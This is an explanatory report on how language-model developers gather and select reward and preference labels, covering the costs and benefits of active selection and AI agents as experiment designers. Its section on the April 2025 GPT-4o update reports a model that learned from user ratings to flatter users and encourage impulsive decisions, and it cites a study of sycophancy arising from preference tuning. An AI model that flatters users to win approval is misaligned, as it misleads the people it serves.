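The last stage of Olmo 3's training used rewards on single answers and needed no pairs of answers. The version that reasons before answering used 104,869 prompts. Programs checked the answers to about 80 per cent of them, by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer, running code against tests, or confirming that the answer followed instructions. A language model scored the answers to the other 20 per cent, which were general chat prompts.

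The developers applied a statistical rule here that resembles the information calculation for a comparison. The model tries each task several times, and if every attempt earns the same reward, the task contributes nothing to training and the algorithm drops it. If the model succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the probability that eight attempts all succeed is 0.95⁸ = 0.66. If it succeeds half the time, all eight attempts will agree in fewer than one case in a hundred. The rule therefore favours tasks of middling difficulty, as p(1 − p) favours near-ties. The program replaces the dropped tasks automatically, so the developers save computing time, though not human labels, without designing anything by hand.

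*K2-Think* (2025) describes another reasoning system, trained on nearly 92,000 prompts with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. One reason it gives is that checking answers directly is simpler and cheaper than training on preferences.

Many requests have no answer that a program can check. For those, developers have begun to use rubrics, written lists of what a good answer should do. A rubric for medical advice might give points for mentioning a dangerous drug interaction and for telling the patient when to see a doctor. A judge model scores each answer against the list.

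*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a large change of this kind at DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. The company replaced conventional reward models, which need extensive human annotation, with rubrics and a judge that reasons about an answer before scoring it. The judge is the model being trained, which learns to answer and to judge at the same time. DeepSeek reports better performance with only a "minimal set of diverse human annotations", but doesn't describe how it chose them. A model that grades itself may miss its own mistakes, so even a few human labels could be an important check.

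Models can write the rubrics too. For *MatrixReward* (2026), a DeepSeek model wrote three to five rubrics for each of 2,560 prompts after reading four answers to each. Other developers prepare a bank of rubrics in advance, but *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that such a bank is hard to extend because a new kind of prompt may need new rubrics and more data filtering.

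Human comparisons are still used. *RRC* (2026) trained reward models for open-ended tasks on 40,500 labelled preferences with written human feedback, from a public collection that *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) introduced. Developers can also use a small number of human labels to guide a much larger number of machine labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models followed nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators and saw up to eight labelled examples before judging each new pair. Which examples people label could matter a good deal in such a system, because the language models may repeat any mistakes or gaps in those examples.

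In these recipes, the share of labels that come from humans ranges from zero in Olmo 3's preference pairs to 100% in HelpSteer3. The large closed labs do not publish comparable figures.

### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

Companies with popular chatbots can also collect preference data from their users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

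OpenAI believes the changes in the GPT-4o update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model trained to win their approval can learn to flatter them. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a copy of the company's first account on its forum, attributes the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

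OpenAI could not have fixed this by collecting more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand of them rated a single answer each week, OpenAI would have as many ratings in about three weeks as there were comparisons behind Llama 2. But a larger sample would only estimate more precisely what users approve of in the moment, just as the chemist's 1,200 runs gave her a more precise estimate of the wrong line. A design that chose the most informative conversations to rate would have had the same problem, because the ratings would still have measured approval in the moment.

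The episode also shows the limits of testing changes separately. OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments independently and then combines them. Each of the main changes had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. The cause could be an interaction between the changes or the sum of several small effects, and separate tests can't distinguish the two. OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

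Sycophancy can also come from sources other than user feedback. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed sycophantically more than twice as often after preference tuning. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs led to less sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs of a large and a small model's answers. Neither set contained thumbs-up data, so developers also need to check what models learn from artificial labels.

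### Active selection for advertisements and rankings

AI companies do use active selection for other kinds of labels. Google, for example, uses it to help find advertisements that break its safety rules. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025), a blogger's summary of Google's work, describes the method as a loop.

1. A language model gives a first label to a large pool of advertisements.
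2. A clustering program finds the confusing cases, where advertisements with different labels look alike.
3. Human experts label only those cases.
4. The developers retrain the model on the experts' labels and repeat the process.

PulseAugur's *Google AI develops active learning to cut LLM training data by 10,000x*, a machine-written news summary, reports that Google cut its training data from 100,000 examples to under 500 and improved agreement with experts by up to 65 per cent. That is a reduction of more than 200-fold, so the 10,000-fold figure in the headline must come from some other comparison. Experts labelled the smaller set, so part of the improvement may be due to better labels rather than better selection.

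Advertising safety suits active selection unusually well. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), who work on a related problem at Google, mention that offensive advertisements are rare and human labels are expensive. If one advertisement in 1,000 breaks a rule, a random sample of 500 will probably contain none. OpenAI has reported using active selection for a similar reason, to train moderation classifiers that detect rare kinds of harmful text. The items being labeled also stay the same while the classifier is trained. Preference data is different because the language model writes new answers after every update, and the developer usually learns something from both answers in a random pair.

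Public rankings of language models offer a closer parallel, because they also depend on comparisons between answers. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena chat with two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024. The site paired closely matched models more often than random selection would have, because their order was the most uncertain. Its creators later developed an adaptive method and found it worked better than random selection.

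The statistical problem is much easier here than in training a reward model. Fifty models can form only 1,225 pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model needs just one score for each model. A reward model may have billions of parameters, and nobody can list all the answers it will have to score. The site's creators also need only the ranking, which is what Zhao and Jun's greedy rule is designed to find, so they have good reason to direct votes to close contests.

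*Bad Students Make Great Teachers*, a Google DeepMind paper on choosing training images for vision models, says that active selection methods are not yet widely adopted. It explains that no single algorithm had worked across different models and tasks, handled very large datasets, and saved computing power after counting the computation used for selection. The paper proposes a method meant to do all of this. The computation needed for selection is also a problem with preference data, as Oh and colleagues' slow active method showed. DeepMind's exploration algorithm is better evidence of interest in such methods than of their use, because its developers tested it with a simulated rater.

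### The people who supply the labels

In 2022, Anthropic hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork to collect preference data. Early in the project, about 20 people had produced about 80 per cent of the data. Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not screen them for whether they picked the right answers. In a later check, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63 per cent of comparisons, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

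The form of payment also affected the data. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. But Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80 per cent of the total. When one set of models responded slowly, workers complained and Anthropic raised their pay.

Meta bought its annotations from specialised vendors. When Touvron and colleagues collected example answers for Llama 2, they found that the choice of vendor or platform could markedly affect the trained model's performance. A lab that buys annotations this way may gain more from choosing its raters well than from choosing its comparisons well, as Liu and colleagues found in their test with prism-alignment.

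Touvron and colleagues do not give the price of a comparison, and one is difficult to infer from business news. In 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, a large supplier of labelled data, but it also hired Scale's chief executive as part of the deal. The price would also depend on the work, since an expert checking a long program needs far more time than a crowd worker picking the friendlier of two short replies.

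### How little the labs disclose

The most detailed descriptions of human comparisons at large labs are now several years old. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found that Anthropic had given no further information about how it selects prompts since its 2022 paper. For Claude 2, the company mentioned adding some non-English human feedback, but the survey found no figures for the amount of preference data in any later work. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is unusually frank about what went wrong, but it omits the weights of the reward signals and how the company chooses which answers people compare.

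The labs may therefore use statistical selection without saying so. A method that cut the number of labels tenfold would be commercially valuable, and Asghari and colleagues withheld some details of their method. An omission from a short product announcement is hardly evidence either way. It is stronger evidence in a document such as *Llama 2*, which covers batches, rating scales, prompts and the mixing of datasets at length. Touvron and colleagues would probably have mentioned a computed design if Meta had used one in 2023.

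## When better selection would pay for a lab

A lab that labels random comparisons may have a sound financial reason for it. Suppose that random selection needs *n* labels at price *c*, and that a better choice of comparisons would give an equally good model with *n*/*g* labels. The lab then saves *nc*(1 − 1/*g*) on labels. Selection pays if

*nc*(1 − 1/*g*) > *E* + *kn*/*g* + *D*,

where *E* is the cost of building the selection system, *k* is the extra computation for each label and *D* is the cost of any delay.

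### The saving at three label prices

Asghari and colleagues measured a gain of about 10 against 200,000 offline labels, but part of that gain came from collecting labels online. A lab that already collects labels online should count only the part that comes from choosing pairs. For that part, 1.2 is a more cautious assumption.

Prices vary even more than gains. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts a machine label at under a cent and a human one at about $1 to more than $10. Experts cost more. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows advertised rates in law, medicine and finance from $24 to $300 an hour in December 2026, depending on the platform, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports up to $400 for attorneys. The vendor also takes a share. Mercor, a large supplier, pays about two thirds of its revenue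 to its contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). At that ratio, an expert who earns $100 an hour and spends 20 minutes on a comparison would cost the lab about $50, the expert price assumed here.

| Price of a label | 200,000 random labels | Saving if *g* = 10 | Saving if *g* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent (machine) | $2,000 | $1,800 | $330 |
| $1 (cheap human) | $200,000 | $180,000 | $33,000 |
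| $50 (expert, assumed) | $10 million | $9 million | $1.7 million |

Suppose two engineers take six months to build the selection system, at $500,000 a year each with overheads, so that *E* is $500,000. At $1 a label, no design can recover that from one collection, because even free labels would save only $200,000. At $50 a label, a gain of 1.2 is enough. The break-even price is $2.78 a label for a gain of 10 and $15 for a gain of 1.2. A lab can also spread the engineering cost over several collections. At $1 a label, a gain of 10 recovers it by the third collection and a gain of 1.2 by the fifteenth.

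The lab doesn't know *g* in advance, and selection can do worse than random. If gains of 1.2 and 0.9 are equally likely, the expected saving on expert labels is about $280,000, which doesn't cover the cost of the engineering.

Extra computation usually costs little. Asghari and colleagues' rule needs 16 answers to each prompt instead of two, and its extra heads add less than 5 per cent to the model's parameters. If an answer has 500 tokens (word fragments) and a million tokens cost $1 to generate, the 14 extra answers add 0.7 cents to each label. Ignoring engineering and delay, selection pays when *g* > 1 + *k*/*c*, so the gain must be above 1.007 for a $1 label and above 1.7 for a one-cent label. Long answers raise these thresholds. With 20,000 tokens of reasoning per answer at $10 a million, *k* is $2.80, and the gain must be above 3.8 for a $1 label but still only above 1.06 for an expert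 label.

### Training costs and better models

Even the larger savings may seem small compared with the cost of training. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of that year's leading models. But their computing cost covers only the final training runs, not research or hardware purchases, and some of the revenue probably came from other customers. Labels are therefore likely to be a smaller part of a lab's budget than the ratio suggests.

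They also report about $500,000 of training compute for one reasoning model, MiniMax-M1. The $1.7 million saving in the table is more than three times that amount, and the $33,000 saving is about 7 per cent of it. Zhu and Kang's figure of $14 million for the model's 140,000 training samples is less useful because it assumes people labelled them at $100 each.

A lab might prefer to keep buying 200,000 labels and get a better model. If selection makes those labels as useful as 200,000 × *g* random ones, matching them by random selection would cost an extra *nc*(*g* − 1), which is *g* times the saving in the table. At $1 per label, a gain of 10 makes this $1.8 million, which easily covers the engineering. A gain of 1.2 makes it $40,000, which is still not enough to cover it.

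The improvement in the model can be slight. On the kind of curve that Asghari and colleagues fitted, multiplying the number of labels by *g* multiplies the model's loss rate by *g*^(−*b*). If *b* is 0.1 (an assumed value) and the model loses 30 per cent of comparisons, a gain of 1.2 lowers that to 29.5 per cent and a gain of 10 lowers it to 23.8 per cent.

Half a point could still be valuable. The blogger willdepue argues in *A Stargate for Data* that a dataset which improves a model by 1 per cent can justify a very high price if it lets the model do all of a job instead of 99 per cent of it. But if a lab can get the same half point by buying 20 per cent more labels for randomly chosen examples, it shouldn't pay more than the price of those labels for better selection. The argument for paying for selection is therefore strongest where a lab can't buy more labels, for example because few people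 are qualified to give them.

### What labs have that a factory lacked

Many engineers at an AI lab can read a paper on active selection and program the method, so the lab, unlike DuPont, doesn't have to teach its staff statistics first. They can put the selection rule in the program that sends comparisons to raters, who see the same screen as before. By contrast, Rothamsted's workers had to spread fertiliser on scattered plots, and a doctor using the CRM has to accept a dose she might not have chosen.

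The lab also pays for the labels and owns the model they improve. In university dose-finding trials, by contrast, the benefit of a better design goes largely to later trials. But teams within a lab can still have different interests. A data team that finds a way to need fewer labels may use computing time that the training team wanted, and a team with a release date gets little from a system that won't be ready until the following release.

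Feedback is fast only when a machine does the judging. According to Lambert, a typical contract for human preference data runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer uses the early deliveries partly to settle the instructions, and expects to discard more of them than of the later ones. By week four or five, the buyer hopes to see the model improve. A small contract costs about $500,000, so even if better selection made every label unnecessary, the saving would only just cover the engineering in the example above.

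At $5 a label, that contract buys nearly 17,000 labels a week. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm would have updated the model 260 times over that many labels. A lab that waits for the whole batch is closer to their periodic method, which retrains the model from scratch and which they call computationally onerous when the periods are short. The lab could still choose each batch by D-optimality, but it would choose all 17,000 pairs based on what the model had learned by the previous week.

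### Deadlines and labels that go stale

Labs have to book experts in mathematics or coding weeks ahead, and Lambert warns that they can't always postpone a collection when they realise that waiting would be better. A team with six weeks of labels on order can't spend the first three building a selector. Random pairs are ready on the first day, and nobody will blame the team for using them if the results disappoint.

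If a week's delay costs the lab $1 million, a selector that is one week late uses up most of the $1.2 million that a gain of 1.2 would save on expert labels after engineering costs. But selection can also save time. 500 experts working 20 hours a week would need nearly seven weeks to make 200,000 comparisons at 20 minutes each. With a gain of 1.2 they would finish about a week earlier, and with a gain of 10 they would finish in under a week.

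Preference labels lose value as the model changes, which is why Meta collected new ones before each round of training. Lambert thinks labs probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model. Selected labels may go out of date sooner than random ones, because they address uncertainties that training soon resolves. In a hypothetical case where 10 per cent of random labels and 25 per cent of selected ones are out of date before training, a gain of 1.2 falls to 1.2 × 0.75/0.90 = 1, and the lab saves nothing. A lab could measure its own percentages. Updating the model after every 64 labels, as Asghari and colleagues did with their simulated rater, should largely avoid the problem within a single training run.

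### Using the labels again

A lab may also want to train next year's model on this year's labels. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested what happens when one model selects the data and a different one is trained on it. In one test, an LSTM, a type of neural network, classified film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy was 67.2 per cent after training on random examples, 67.0 per cent on examples it had selected itself, and 65.1 per cent on examples selected by an older kind of model. When the task was to find names in text, however, training on data selected by another model gave slightly better results than training on random data.

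Those models had very different architectures, whereas nearly all of today's language models are transformers. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that training one transformer on data selected using another is generally reasonable, with exceptions. The 2018 result therefore probably overstates the risk for a lab that replaces one transformer with another.

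A change of purpose may do more harm than a change of model. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, the pairs that produced the best language model also produced by far the worst reward model. A lab that selects pairs for one kind of training can't assume they will suit another, and it may not yet know which kinds it will want to do.

Keeping some random labels is a partial remedy. Lowell and colleagues object that collecting random data to check a selection method defeats the method's purpose, which is to save labels. That is a serious problem for a small project, but a lab that would otherwise buy 200,000 expert labels could afford 5,000 random ones. They would cost $250,000, or 15 per cent of the saving from a gain of 1.2, and the lab could use them both to measure the gain and for training.

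### AI agents as experiment designers

If AI agents can plan experiments, a shortage of trained people may no longer hold a method back. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight research tasks, such as choosing training text and modelling human preferences. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and took the best expert attempt at each task as the standard.

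Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as that standard, so where the best expert needed 23 hours to reach a score, the model would need about 10. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied greatly between tasks. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was real. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed, so it usually had no valid estimate of error, which was Fisher's second aim. This would matter a good deal in testing selection rules, because Oh and colleagues' results varied so much between runs that an agent could easily adopt a rule that was merely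 lucky. The experts, however, kept the old habit of making only one change per experiment.

Choosing labels differs from choosing research experiments. A researcher picks a few dozen large experiments and can think about each for an hour. With 16 answers to each of 200,000 prompts, there are 24 million possible pairs, and paying an agent to reason about each pair would cost far more than the labels. Choosing labels therefore requires a formula that scores all the pairs quickly. The answers also change as the language model trains, whereas a TasteVal task stays the same.

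TasteVal's tasks also come with a clear score, while raters' preferences are an uncertain measure of what the lab wants. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert standard. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts hadn't attempted the tasks without the scoring function.

An agent is therefore more useful for writing and testing the selection rule than for applying it. If it cut the engineering cost from $500,000 to $50,000, the break-even price for a gain of 1.2 would fall from $15 a label to $1.50. Selection would then be worth its cost for many ordinary human labels. But the agent could not make a vendor deliver faster, and it would need real labels or a trustworthy simulated rater to test its rule.

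People would also still have to decide what the labels should measure. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. When Anthropic tested models on choosing between safety research proposals, the best model agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers.

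### Cheap machine labels and scarce expert checks

At a cent each, 200,000 machine labels cost $2,000, so choosing them carefully saves almost nothing. Finding out where the machine is wrong is the expensive part. Lambert describes sending the hard cases to people, which requires a lab to decide which cases are hard.

Suppose 10 per cent of the 200,000 machine labels are wrong, and the lab can afford 5,000 expert checks at $50 each. A second machine judge disagrees with the first on a quarter of the pairs. Where they disagree, 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, compared with 3.3 per cent where they agree. Random checks would find about 500 errors, while checking only the disagreements would find about 1,500. But checking only the disagreements would find none of the 5,000 errors that both judges make.

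If the lab mainly wants to know the overall error rate, the most precise plan assigns checks to each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it. That puts 46 per cent of the checks on the disagreements and the rest on pairs where the judges agree. The estimate is as precise as one from about 7,200 random checks, which would cost roughly $110,000 more. An engineer could set up the plan in a few days, once a small random sample had given rough error rates for the two groups.
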